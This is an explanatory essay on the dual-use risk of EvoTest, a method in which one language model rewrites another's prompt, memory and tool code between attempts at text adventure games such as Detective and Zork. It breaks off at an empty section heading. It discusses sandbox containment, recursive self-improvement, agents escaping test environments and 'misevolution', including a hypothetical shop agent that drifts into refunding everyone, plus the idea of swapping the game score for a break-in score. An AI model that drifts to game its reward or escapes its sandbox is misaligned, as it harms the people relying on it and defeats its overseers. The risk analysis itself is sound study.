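# Dual-use risk in research on self-improving agents in sandboxed text games

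## The question and the terms it uses

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes itself in response to the results of its attempts at a task. Some researchers develop such agents on text adventure games, in which a program describes a world in words, accepts typed commands and awards points. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, in which an agent plays the same game fifty times in a row and a second language model rewrites the agent's instructions, memory, settings and tool code between attempts. The paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. One paragraph of its ethics statement concerns dual use, the possibility that work done for a legitimate purpose could also be used to cause harm.

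He and colleagues write that research on self-improving agents contributes to a long-term vision of more capable and independent AI, and that this technology could have dual-use potential "in the distant future". But they describe their own work as very early and foundational, and as taking place in a "non-physical, and non-real-world gaming environment". They add that measuring how agents learn in a sandbox is a critical step towards safer and more reliable AI.

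The remark about the distant future is about a whole line of technology, while the remarks about an early stage and a game are about a single paper. A reader could accept that nothing left the game and still doubt that the technology's harmful uses are far off, or the reverse. The claim about safety is also separate, because the same work can make AI both more reliable and easier to misuse.

He and colleagues also mention that the games and software they used are publicly available. They list this under research integrity, next to the facts that the study involved no human subjects and no personal data, and do not offer it as an answer on dual use. Public availability can support arguments either way. Games that anyone could already download give a would-be attacker nothing new, which matters if the concern is marginal risk, meaning the risk a piece of work adds to what people could already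 do without it. But public games also make the experiment easier to repeat and alter. The new thing in the paper is the method of improvement, and we can learn very little about that from the availability of the games.

The paragraph on dual use is four sentences long, which is consistent with the field's guidelines. ICLR's Code of Ethics calls for a discussion of wider impacts "whenever necessary". The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tells contributors to discuss possible harms while avoiding excessive speculation. The brevity is therefore not a sign of carelessness, but it leaves the reader to work out how confining the agents to a game affects the danger of the research.

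### Agents, text games and sandboxes

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, it answers and stops. According to Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, a model becomes an agent when it repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result, with access to tools and memory. A model that is called only once does not qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts more weight on independence. It defines an agent as a system that makes plans and carries out tasks of several steps with little or no human oversight, and its examples include creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents. A program that plays a text game fits both definitions, but its actions are short commands to a fictional world,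 so calling it an agent does not imply that it can do everything in those examples.

According to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022), the first verified text game, also known as interactive fiction, is *Colossal Cave Adventure*, which Will Crowther created in 1975 and Don Woods expanded and released two years later. *Zork* followed, and machine-learning researchers still use it. In these games, the player types free text and a component called a parser interprets it.

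A few moves from *Detective*, one of the games in the EvoTest experiments, show how this works. The player is investigating the murder of a mayor and comes to a closet with a gun on the floor. The agent types "take pistol", and the game replies "taken" and adds ten points. Shortly afterwards, in one of its early attempts, the agent walks west along a street, types "west" again, reads that it cannot go that way, and types "west" once more. The only penalty is a lost turn. The agent learns from such errors over fifty attempts. Improvement over repeated attempts while the system is in use is called test-time learning.

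The game's score serves as a verifier, a signal the agent can reliably use to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so nobody has to judge each playthrough. But the signal is sparse. Unlocking a door, for example, may earn no points even when the rest of the game depends on it.

EvoTest takes its games from Jericho, a collection that Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019). They sorted the games by difficulty and described *Detective* as one of the easiest, which learning agents of the time could already finish, though without collecting every point. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked about *Zork I*, could identify the game, vaguely recall locations and objects, and offer a walkthrough. A model that plays a well-known public game may be partly remembering it, so a high score is uncertain evidence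 of what the agent worked out for itself.

A sandbox is an environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. A text game is a very narrow sandbox, because the player can only send words to a parser. Other sandboxes allow a program to do much more. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect's standard agent can run system commands and Python code inside a Docker container, a software enclosure that separates a program from the rest of the machine. The agent can therefore write and run a new program during a test.

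EvoTest is mostly at the narrow end. The agent's moves are confined to the game, but the system as a whole is not entirely. The second model's rewrites include a short Python function that summarises progress in the game, and the surrounding software has to run this function outside the game. The system also uses the internet to reach language models on outside servers. Neither is unusual or alarming in itself, but anyone judging containment should specify whether they mean the agent's moves or the whole system.

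### Configuration, weights and recursive self-improvement

What changes when an agent improves? Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the general case as

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

where Π is the agent system before the change, τ is the record of what it did, r is the feedback it received and Π′ is the system afterwards. Π includes the language model, its prompt and memory, its tools, and the structure that connects them, so an update can alter any of these. Gao and colleagues also set conditions. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must have a lasting effect on behaviour, and the system must do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. An agent that follows a new instruction for one conversation does not qualify.

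The main practical division is between the model's weights and its configuration. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The configuration is everything else: the prompt, memory, settings and tool code, all of which a person or another program can rewrite without retraining the model. Many papers call it a scaffold or harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, with gains that can spread across varied tasks, and changes to the configuration as faster and easier to reverse. He and colleagues change the configuration and keep the backbone model, the language model that it steers, the same from the first game to the last.

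They regard this as a limit on how far the agent can improve. If a game required a form of spatial reasoning that the backbone model had never mastered, rewriting prompts or memory would not supply it. They also expect the lessons to be brittle. For example, a plan for opening a door may fail if the key is in a different room.

*Audit the Scaffold* argues that frozen weights alone do not show that an agent's abilities are fixed. It treats the system as a pair, the frozen weights W and the changeable code C, and recommends checking whether what the pair can do is effectively fixed or still expanding. This is less opposed to the position of He and colleagues than it looks, because they are writing about skills the model lacks, whereas *Audit the Scaffold* is concerned with what a model can do once its tools change. For example, a model that multiplies badly will multiply well if it learns to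 call a calculator. How much this matters for EvoTest depends on how many new tools its rewrites can introduce, which is probably few in a text game.

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea than either kind of change because it requires the gains from one cycle to increase the capacity for making further gains. A change to one component does not necessarily do this. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive self-improvement is a feedback process across technological development, which can involve many agents, human researchers and automated tests, and does not require one program to rewrite its own code.

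Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by what defines "better". In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves, and nothing external keeps them fixed. Nearly all the papers they survey belong to the bounded kind.

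In EvoTest, the game's designers fixed the score long ago, and the second model, which rewrites the agent, works from the same master instructions throughout. The agent therefore gets better at *Detective* without the second model getting better at improving it. This loop is bounded, but the experiment may still be relevant to recursive self-improvement, because that process could span a whole field and draw on methods from bounded experiments. There is some evidence of this wider process. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that as of May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged, while the choice of research direction remained a bottleneck. Any estimate of how far away the "distant future" is has to start from figures like this.

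### Four possible carriers of risk

After an experiment like this is published, risk could still come from the experimental run, what the agent learned, the published method, or the experiment's contribution to longer-term AI development. Assessing each of these risks requires different evidence.

The run is the period in which the agent acts. The concern is that its actions or the code it writes could have effects outside the environment meant to contain it. Reports of agents escaping test environments are the most direct evidence, provided those environments resemble the one in question. A description of the commands the set-up permits is also useful. The confinement clause in the EvoTest ethics statement addresses risk from the run, and is most persuasive about that risk.

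What the agent learns is saved in a file that remains after the run. By the fiftieth attempt at *Detective*, the prompt had become a walkthrough worth 330 of 360 points, ending with directions through a hotel to the killer's room. That information is harmless. The learning would matter if it improved the agent's performance on tasks it hadn't practised, which is called transfer, or made the agent less careful in general. Controlled experiments can test both possibilities, but results from retraining a model's weights may not hold for an agent that rewrites only its configuration, such as its prompt. One advantage of a prompt is that people can read it line by line and delete what they dislike.

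The published method is the improvement loop, separate from any game. EvoTest provides its source code, prints the full instructions for the rewriting model, and promises to release complete logs, random seeds and the initial prompts. This is good scientific practice, but it also means that others can use the method outside the sandbox from the day of publication. TMLR's guidance distinguishes harm that stems from a paper's methodology from harm that stems from its application, and notes that the application is sometimes incidental: a paper that classifies people by ethnicity could make the same technical point by classifying birds. Likewise, if the game is incidental to EvoTest, someone could replace it with a more harmful task that also yields a score, and the game's harmlessness would then be little evidence that the method is harmless. Experiments that apply similar loops to hacking provide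 direct evidence on whether the loop would still work after such a replacement, and observing what people do with the released code shows whether anyone has tried.

The contribution to longer-term development is the hardest to assess. TMLR's guidelines acknowledge that real-world effects often emerge from the cumulative progress of many papers, which makes it difficult to attribute them to any single one. Researchers' statements and surveys of the field give some indication of where the work is heading, and records of later use can show which ideas others took up, but none of these isolates a single paper's share. A small share still counts, particularly when the same defence would apply to a thousand other papers.

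Arguments from definitions can establish whether work counts as dual-use research, for which formal tests exist, but they cannot establish how likely or how large a harm would be.

### Misuse and unintended harm

Each of the four carriers could lead to harm through deliberate misuse or unintentionally. In deliberate misuse, someone uses the research to cause harm. For example, they might take a self-improvement loop and replace the game with a program that awards points whenever an attempted break-in gets further. Unintended harm could occur if a shop lets a customer-service agent rewrite its own instructions to raise satisfaction ratings, and the agent settles on granting refunds to everyone who complains. Researchers use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that unintentionally makes an agent less safe.

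Under the ICLR code, those whose well-intended actions cause harm must undo or mitigate it as far as they can. If harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified. Neither rule quite fits the central case of dual use, in which the researcher means no harm but a later user does. In its guidelines, TMLR comes closer by asking contributors to consider malicious use, as well as serious accidents and security vulnerabilities in deployed applications.

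The distinction between deliberate misuse and unintended drift affects which precautions make sense. Restricting access to code may hinder a malicious user, but it doesn't help a developer whose own agent has drifted. Testing an agent each time it rewrites itself may catch drift, but a malicious user will skip the test. During a run in a text game, unintended harm is more likely than misuse because the experimenters don't want their agent to reach anything outside the sandbox. After publication, both are possible.

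In the ethics statement, "dual-use potential" most naturally refers to misuse, while the hope for "safer and more reliable AI systems" has more to do with accidents. Preventing accidents does not automatically offset the risk of misuse. An agent that stops repeating its mistakes is safer to use for legitimate tasks, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

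## How an agent improves itself at a text game

He et al. call the model that plays the game the Actor and the model that rewrites its configuration the Evolver. Neither model's weights change, so everything the system learns is stored as text, numbers or short pieces of code. How the two models work together matters for the dual-use question because it shows how much of the improvement is specific to one game and how much comes from a method that might work elsewhere.

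### From one attempt to the next

He and colleagues write the configuration as

χ = (p, M, h, u)

where p is the prompt, M is the memory, h is a set of numerical settings (hyperparameters) and u is the set of tool-use routines. The prompt starts out almost empty. In the game *Library*, it is a single sentence: "Explore systematically and examine objects to make progress."

The Actor then plays one episode, which runs from the start of the game until the game ends or the moves run out. At each step, the model receives the game's latest text, the prompt and anything the tool-use routines have added, and replies with a command. The configuration stays fixed until the episode ends, even if the Actor keeps repeating the same mistake.

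Afterwards the Evolver receives the full transcript and the Actor's prompt. Its instructions have four parts, one for each component of the configuration. For the prompt, it has to list every action that raised the score or proved necessary, in order and with the exact wording, followed by actions to avoid. If the agent hasn't yet won, it adds a plan for further exploration. The exact wording matters because parsers need precise commands. About halfway through the *Detective* session, the Actor met a man it had to shoot and typed "use gun", and the game prompted it for a target. Having the full command in the prompt would save that turn next time.

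To build the memory, the Evolver picks out each moment when the score went up. One entry from *Detective* pairs the description of the mayor's living room with the command "get wood" and a gain of ten points. The system stores the description as a hash, a short code computed from the text. When the same description appears again, the system finds the entry and gives the Actor a hint that the command worked there before. An ordinary hash matches only identical text, so the system can't find the entry if the description differs by even one word. Failures mostly become warnings in the prompt, such as a note that going west from a certain hallway leads nowhere.

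The main numerical setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The instructions suggest raising it if the Actor got stuck in a loop and lowering it if the Actor strayed from a good plan. The tool-use routines include a sentence about how to use the memory. Over the session, this sentence is supposed to change from a hint into a rule that the Actor must consult its memory before every move. The routines also include the Python function that summarises progress so that the Actor doesn't have to reread the whole history.

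The Evolver combines its changes into one or more new configurations, which He and colleagues call children of the one that has just played.

### Choosing the next configuration

A child may be an improvement or a mistake, and finding out costs an episode. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. EvoTest uses a standard solution called the upper confidence bound. It gives each candidate the value

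mean score + β√(log N / (1 + n))

where n is the number of episodes the candidate has played, N is the number of episodes completed so far and β is a constant. The candidate with the highest value plays next. The mean favours configurations with a good record, while the other term is a bonus for those with little record, and it shrinks as n grows.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Six episodes are over, so N = 6. The parent configuration has played five of them and averaged 0.6 of the available points. Its child has not played at all, and we count its mean as 0. With natural logarithms, the values are

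parent: 0.6 + β√(1.792/6) ≈ 0.6 + 0.546β

child: 0 + β√(1.792/1) ≈ 1.339β

The child wins once β exceeds about 0.76. Below that, the parent plays again.

He et al. leave the value of β and the number of children to their code repository. The right β also depends on how the software counts the score. If it used raw points, a parent averaging 60% of the available points would be selected over an untried child until β reached about 273 in *Detective* (360 points), but only about 5.3 in *Zork3* (seven points).

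If all untried children count as 0, the formula gives them equal values and can't identify the most promising one. It becomes useful once a child has a record. He and colleagues found that a greedy version, without the exploration bonus, tended to stick with a configuration that had been lucky once, and its scores then collapsed. They describe the parent as a safety net the system can return to. However, the rule they print chooses only between the configuration that has just played and its children. Read literally, it would discard an older parent as soon as a child replaced it, so the safety net works only if the software keeps old configurations available.

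The selection rule depends only on the score, so it would favour a high-scoring configuration even if the experimenters disliked how it earned its points. This hardly matters in *Detective*, where the worst available behaviour is fictional, but anyone who moved the loop to a different task would bring this rule with it.

### The games and the measure

The games run through Jericho, free Python software that passes a typed command to a game and returns the game's text and score. In an example from *Interactive Fiction Games*, a 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. A language model has a large advantage over a program that searches blindly, because it has already learned that people open doors and read notes.

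*TALES* (2025), a suite of text games for testing agents, lists 54 games under Jericho. He and colleagues chose six of them: *Detective*, *Library*, *Temple*, *Balances*, *Zork1* and *Zork3*. *Interactive Fiction Games* ranks the first three in the easiest of three difficulty tiers and the others in the middle one. None comes from the hardest tier, whose puzzles challenge even skilled human players.

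A session consists of 50 episodes of one game, each with at most 110 steps. The game returns to its opening state after every episode, so a sustained rise in the score has to come from changes to the configuration. The reset also gives the agent the same puzzles every time, with the same objects in the same places. This works well for measuring learning on one task, but it does little to reward learning anything more general.

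He and colleagues summarise each session with a number they call the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(50)] / (50 × R_max)

R(1) is the score in the first episode, and so on, and R_max is the highest possible score in the game. The AUC is the average score as a share of that maximum. An agent that scored nothing in the first 25 episodes and the maximum in the next 25 would get 0.5, the same as one that scored half the maximum throughout. Faster learning raises the AUC, but the AUC doesn't show how good the agent was at the end.

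### How much the agent improves

The main experiments ran the Actor on either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and used OpenAI's o3 as the Evolver. Across the six games, EvoTest averaged 0.47 with Gemini and 0.50 with Claude. The same models without learning averaged 0.11 and 0.12. EvoPrompt, an earlier method that evolves only the prompt, reached 0.34 and 0.36.

Online reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights after each episode according to the points it earned, averaged 0.30. That comparison favors EvoTest because the reinforcement learning ran on a different model, Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. In a fairer test on three of the games, He and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as both Actor and Evolver, and EvoTest averaged 0.35 against 0.31 for reinforcement learning. Using o3 as the Evolver raised EvoTest's average to 0.40. EvoTest still scored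 higher than reinforcement learning, but much of its lead in the main results seems to come from the models it uses.

The averages hide a wide spread between games. The AUC figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the walkthrough lengths come from Jericho.

| Game | Maximum score | Steps in walkthrough | AUC without learning | AUC with EvoTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detective* | 360 | 51 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
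| *Library* | 30 | 52 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| *Zork3* | 7 | 273 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| *Balances* | 51 | 122 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| *Temple* | 35 | 182 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| *Zork1* | 350 | 400 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The limit of 110 steps probably explains a good part of this. The *Detective* walkthrough is half that long, while the *Zork1* walkthrough is almost four times the limit. The frequency of rewards matters too. *Detective* awards points about every two steps and *Zork3* about every 39, so the Evolver can learn far more from a *Detective* transcript about which actions worked. The agent's score on *Zork1* rose from roughly 10 points to 49, about the same relative improvement as on *Detective*. The low score on *Zork1* therefore shows that the loop doesn't finish a long task within a short limit, but it is poor evidence that the loop fails on hard tasks.

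The *Detective* result is hard to reconcile with the printed transcripts. An AUC of 0.94 means an average of about 338 points per attempt, including the weak early ones, yet the walkthrough in the agent's last prompt is supposed to earn only 330. The transcripts may come from a weaker run. Five repetitions averaged 0.93 with little variation, so the large gain over the non-learning agent looks reliable, although the last few points of it are uncertain.

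EvoTest also learns quickly. The best agent that *Interactive Fiction Games* tested on *Detective* in 2019 averaged 198 points after 1.6 million interactions with the game, while an EvoTest session allows at most 5,500. However, the 2019 agent had to learn the game almost from nothing, whereas EvoTest starts with a model trained on a great deal of text, possibly including walkthroughs.

### Which parts do the work

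He and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the effect. On *Detective*, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.52 without prompt rewriting, to 0.68 without the bandit rule, and to 0.82 without the memory. The adjustable settings and the tool-use routines mattered much less; without them, the AUC was 0.89 and 0.91 respectively. The Python function is one of the tool-use routines, so an experimenter worried about running generated code could probably leave it out with little loss in performance.

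The Evolver's instructions mattered a great deal. When He and colleagues replaced them with a general request to analyse the attempt and improve the prompt, the *Detective* score dropped to 0.65, the same as EvoPrompt's. Most of the method's value is therefore in a page or two of English, which the paper prints. Someone reusing it would need to adapt those instructions to a new task, but would not need to reconstruct a complicated program.

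Scores fall gradually as the Evolver gets weaker, but the loop does not depend on having the best model available. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3 as the Evolver, the score on *Detective* was 0.90. It was 0.82 with Qwen3-32B and 0.68 with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Even 0.68 is more than three times the score without learning. On *Zork1*, the agent scored 0.07 with Qwen3-8B as the Evolver, half of its score with o3 but still above the non-learning agent's 0.03.

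To test the effect of a stronger Actor, He and colleagues ran EvoTest with GPT-5.1 on *Detective*, *Zork1* and *Balances*. The average score rose from 0.17 without learning to 0.57 with EvoTest, a gain of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that stronger models benefit disproportionately. The absolute gain was larger with GPT-5.1, but the relative gain was slightly smaller. EvoTest multiplied GPT-5.1's score by a little over three, compared with about four for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

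### Later runs of the same method

Several researchers at the National University of Singapore, where most of the EvoTest team works, have since run EvoTest as a comparison for newer methods. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) again used Gemini 2.5 Flash, over 50 episodes. EvoTest averaged 21.5 points on *Library*, 46.8 on *Zork1* and 2.6 on *Zork3*. These scores are 0.72, 0.13 and 0.37 of the maximum, close to the original figures. The two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication, but it suggests that the original results weren't due to one lucky set of runs.

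*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran EvoTest with a newer backbone model, Gemini 3 Flash, and got different results. Averaged over the last five episodes, EvoTest scored 314 points on *Detective*, against 70 without learning. It barely gained on *Zork1*, with 42.0 against 39.8, and did slightly worse than the non-learning agent on *Zork3*, with 2.4 against 2.8. The non-learning agent had averaged only 8.5 points on *Zork1* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newer model alone raised the score by most of what fifty rounds of rewriting had previously added.

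This conflicts with the finding that stronger models gain more from EvoTest. The choice of Evolver may explain part of the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash probably filled both roles in the *APEX* experiments. It is not yet clear how much EvoTest will still help as models improve. Its marginal risk is therefore uncertain too, because a method adds less when a better model can do the same thing on its own.

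*APEX* also offers an explanation for the weak results, which it calls exploration collapse. Once an agent finds a routine that earns points, it repeats it and stops looking for anything better. The clearest demonstration used an older method, Reflexion, in a small maze. The learning agent settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80, which a non-learning agent sometimes reached by wandering. Reflexion improves an agent by adding written reflections to its prompt, so EvoTest could plausibly have the same problem, but the maze experiment doesn't show that it does.

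Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, gave agents only six episodes per game. Gemini 3 Flash was again the Actor, but GPT-5 made the changes between episodes. EvoTest averaged 205 points on *Detective*, compared with 122 without learning, and 48 on *Zork1*, compared with 40. Lou and colleagues then added another loop that rewrote the improvement instructions and kept a revision only if it helped agents learn faster across several games. With the resulting instructions, the average on *Detective* rose to 253.

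Unlike EvoTest, *Meta-TTL* improves both the player and the process that improves the player. This is a small step towards recursive self-improvement, although Lou and colleagues freeze the new instructions before the final tests, and people still choose the games and the measure of success.

### What fifty attempts leave behind

The game *Library* shows what the agent accumulates. The player has to get a biography of Graham Nelson from a locked room of rare books. On its first attempt, the Actor got the book but became stuck at the security alarm. It wrongly blamed the lock and kept relocking the room.

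The next prompt already contained a route in which the Actor gives the attendant an identity card in exchange for a key, goes upstairs, unlocks the room, takes the biography and returns the key. By episode 11, the prompt also included a computer lab, where asking a technician about the security gates makes him leave, so the player can take an encyclopedia and give it to the librarian for two more points. The prompt listed 19 confirmed points at that stage and 24 by episode 49. The additional five came from searching one set of shelves.

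The prompt that He and colleagues print records two points for asking the technician about the gates, although they describe the action as having no immediate reward and say the Evolver worked out its value from the story. Those points are enough to explain why the action stayed in the walkthrough, so the example is weak evidence that the Evolver can find useful actions the score does not reward.

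The last prompt contains some general advice that looks more transferable, such as to visit every room, examine and search things, and ask characters about any new noun. However, the Evolver's instructions already suggest visiting every room and systematically looking, examining and searching, so much of that advice came from the researchers rather than from fifty attempts at the game. The agent itself mostly added a list of places, objects and commands in one fictional library. This case study gives little reason to expect EvoTest's prompts to help an agent with other tasks, though whether practice on games can do so is a separate question.

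The agent had not fully explored *Library* by episode 49. Its prompt from that episode still ends with a list of unexplored areas, which the Evolver is supposed to write only when the agent has yet to win. He et al. report that EvoTest won both *Detective* and *Library*, which no other method in their comparison did, so the *Library* win may have come in a different run.

### Costs and limits

In each episode, EvoTest makes up to 110 calls to the Actor to play the game, then one call to the Evolver to update the agent. The update takes 20 to 30 seconds. The methods that retrained a model's weights needed 5 to 10 minutes per update on four NVIDIA H100s, expensive processors built for AI. EvoTest runs on an ordinary computer with a network connection, because the language models run on their providers' machines.

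In two comparisons on web tasks, such as finding information on a shopping site, letting an agent improve itself with EvoTest added about a tenth to the cost of running it. Li, Lin and colleagues put the cost at $220 with EvoTest, $200 for an agent that did not learn, and about $9,900 for a method that retrained a large model. In the *APEX* experiments, 812 web tasks with five attempts each cost $306 with EvoTest and $278 without learning. Anyone who can afford to run an agent repeatedly can therefore afford to let it improve itself this way, so cost offers almost no protection against misuse of the method.

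Dependence on hosted models might give providers some control, since they can refuse a customer or block certain requests. But the test with Qwen3-32B in both roles shows that the loop also works, at least on three text games, with a model people can run on their own hardware. This reduces the providers' control but doesn't remove it, because the score was lower and the hardware is not cheap.

He and colleagues acknowledge more substantial limits. The backbone model caps the agent's performance, the lessons are brittle (which they call "strategic overfitting"), and the method depends on a capable Evolver. They also warn that their simple search may settle on a mediocre strategy in complex games.

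The EvoTest paper proposes ways around some of these limits. One is to collect the strategies that agents develop on particular tasks and distil them into a library of general skills. Another is to combine EvoTest's quick changes with slow retraining of the backbone model over hundreds of sessions, so that the model itself learns. Either would make the system more useful but would also weaken the argument that what an agent learns in a text game stays there.

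## Arguments from definitions: when research counts as dual-use

Almost anything useful can also do harm, so a definition of dual use can guide people only if it excludes some things. Governments and AI companies have written several narrower tests, usually to decide when to impose consequences such as the loss of a grant or a halt to development. Nobody wrote these tests for text games, and they produce different results for EvoTest.

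### Direct misapplication

The most familiar test comes from biology. In 2012 the US government defined dual-use research of concern as life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, for example to public health, agriculture or national security. The typical worry was an experiment that made a virus spread more easily, because the method would be dangerous without further development.

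That wording is no longer in force. A successor policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that week the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, withdrew its notice on how to apply it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The current rules are in the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the earlier policies in July 2026. They bar federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and no longer use direct misapplication as the test. An experiment on a biological agent falls under the term if it could seriously harm society and is intended or reasonably likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible. Agencies had until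 mid-November to issue guidance. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH kept potentially dangerous projects paused until its own requirements were ready.

EvoTest involves no biological agent, so the policy doesn't apply to it. The policy also permits purely computational research, even software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. This exemption doesn't mean the government has found such software harmless, since the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

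The reasoning behind the older test is more useful here than its legal scope. Someone could misapply the improvement loop, unlike a walkthrough of *Detective*, but only after supplying a harmful task, a way to score it and new instructions for the Evolver. On a strict reading of "directly", those extra steps put EvoTest outside the definition.

The strict reading, which counts research as dual-use only if it can be misused without modification, suits biology better than software. Redirecting a virology experiment takes a laboratory and scarce skills, whereas redirecting a program may take a few days of editing. The need for modification therefore offers little protection against misuse unless the modification is difficult, and we can only find out whether it is by trying it or watching others try.

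The 2026 policy also defines "potential" more tightly than He and colleagues do. An experiment has the potential for a bad outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The phrase "in the distant future" concerns timing rather than probability. A distant harm could still be very likely, and He and colleagues don't say in their ethics statement how likely they think it is.

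### Exemptions for basic research and public information

Export-control law starts from lists of items. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence for the items it lists. It exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. The US Export Administration Regulations exclude published information and "fundamental research", meaning research that is ordinarily published and shared widely, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The new life-sciences policy leaves the US export rules in place.

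The EU exempts research based on its purpose, while the US exempts it based on its openness. He et al. call their work foundational but also want to build more useful agents, so lawyers could disagree about whether it is basic research in the EU sense. It fits the American definition more easily. Although the first author did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, company research can qualify if the researchers are free to publish it.

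EvoTest is almost certainly free of export controls. A program for playing text adventures is unlikely to be on a control list, and the paper and code are already public. The team also worked in Singapore, which has its own export law.

But that result has little to do with danger. If a technology is on the list, sending it privately to one foreign colleague may require a licence, while sending the same colleague a link to a public copy does not. Legislators exempt public copies because licensing can't recall what everyone already has and because science depends on open exchange. Both are reasons not to control something, and they would apply equally to a harmful method that was already online.

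The public-domain exemption also does not help someone who is still deciding whether to publish. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to send a paper on a transmissible bird-flu virus to an American journal, and it rejected the argument that the work was basic research. A higher court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. The case illustrates the difference between information that is already public, such as the games used in EvoTest, and a new result that researchers want to publish, such as EvoTest's improvement loop before it was published.

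### Marginal risk

Much of the reasoning about marginal risk comes from the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that anyone making a claim about the danger of releasing a model should specify the threat, what people could already do without the model, and how well existing defences work. All three are needed to estimate how much risk the release adds.

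AI companies use similar reasoning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, requires a tracked risk to be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same outcome with, for example, the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

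EvoTest reports average scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash of 0.11 for the non-learning agent, 0.34 for the best earlier method and 0.47 for its own method, which are enough for a simple version of this calculation.

Total gain from learning: 0.47 − 0.11 = 0.36

Already available: 0.34 − 0.11 = 0.23

New with EvoTest: 0.47 − 0.34 = 0.13

So anyone could have gotten nearly two thirds of the improvement by using an earlier published method. The split with Claude 4 Sonnet is almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.14.

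Someone who already had the older methods also gained a great deal from EvoTest on only two short games, *Detective* and *Library*. EvoTest's average advantage falls to about 0.11 when it is compared with the best earlier method on each game, and these two games account for about 85% of that. On *Temple*, EvoTest scored 0.31 against 0.30 for an earlier method.

The size of a paper's marginal contribution depends on the choice of baseline. Reflexion, published in 2023, averaged 0.32 in the same comparison. EvoPrompt, from 2024, added 0.02 to that, and EvoTest added another 0.13. Researchers can always call the latest paper's contribution modest by comparing it with its predecessors, even though the sequence as a whole more than quadrupled the score. With a baseline of 2021, the entire gain would count as new, and so would the language model that plays the game. The main weakness of marginal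 reasoning is that reviewers can use it to clear every paper in a series without assessing the papers' combined effect.

Competition between companies creates a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but if every company takes its rivals' behaviour as given, each can conclude that its own contribution to the risk is small, even as the total keeps rising.

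A fixed baseline prevents some of this drift, but we can't use it to work out how much of the total one paper contributed. It is better to judge a single publication's effect against the latest methods and the field's progress against an older baseline.

None of these figures measures harm. The 0.13 is the share of points an agent earned for actions in a story, averaged over fifty attempts. Game designers assigned those points, and nobody is worse off when an agent earns more of them. A higher score might not make an agent any better at breaking into a computer. A small improvement could also matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold, which an average score can hide. If a break-in requires ten steps, for example, an agent that reliably completes only nine fails, and a slightly better agent gets in.

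The marginal test gives a fairly clear result for games but does not settle the question of risk. To estimate marginal risk, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the same earlier methods on a harmful task instead of the games. They would also need to consider the target's defences and whether anyone who wanted to cause harm would choose this method over an easier one.

### Differential technological development

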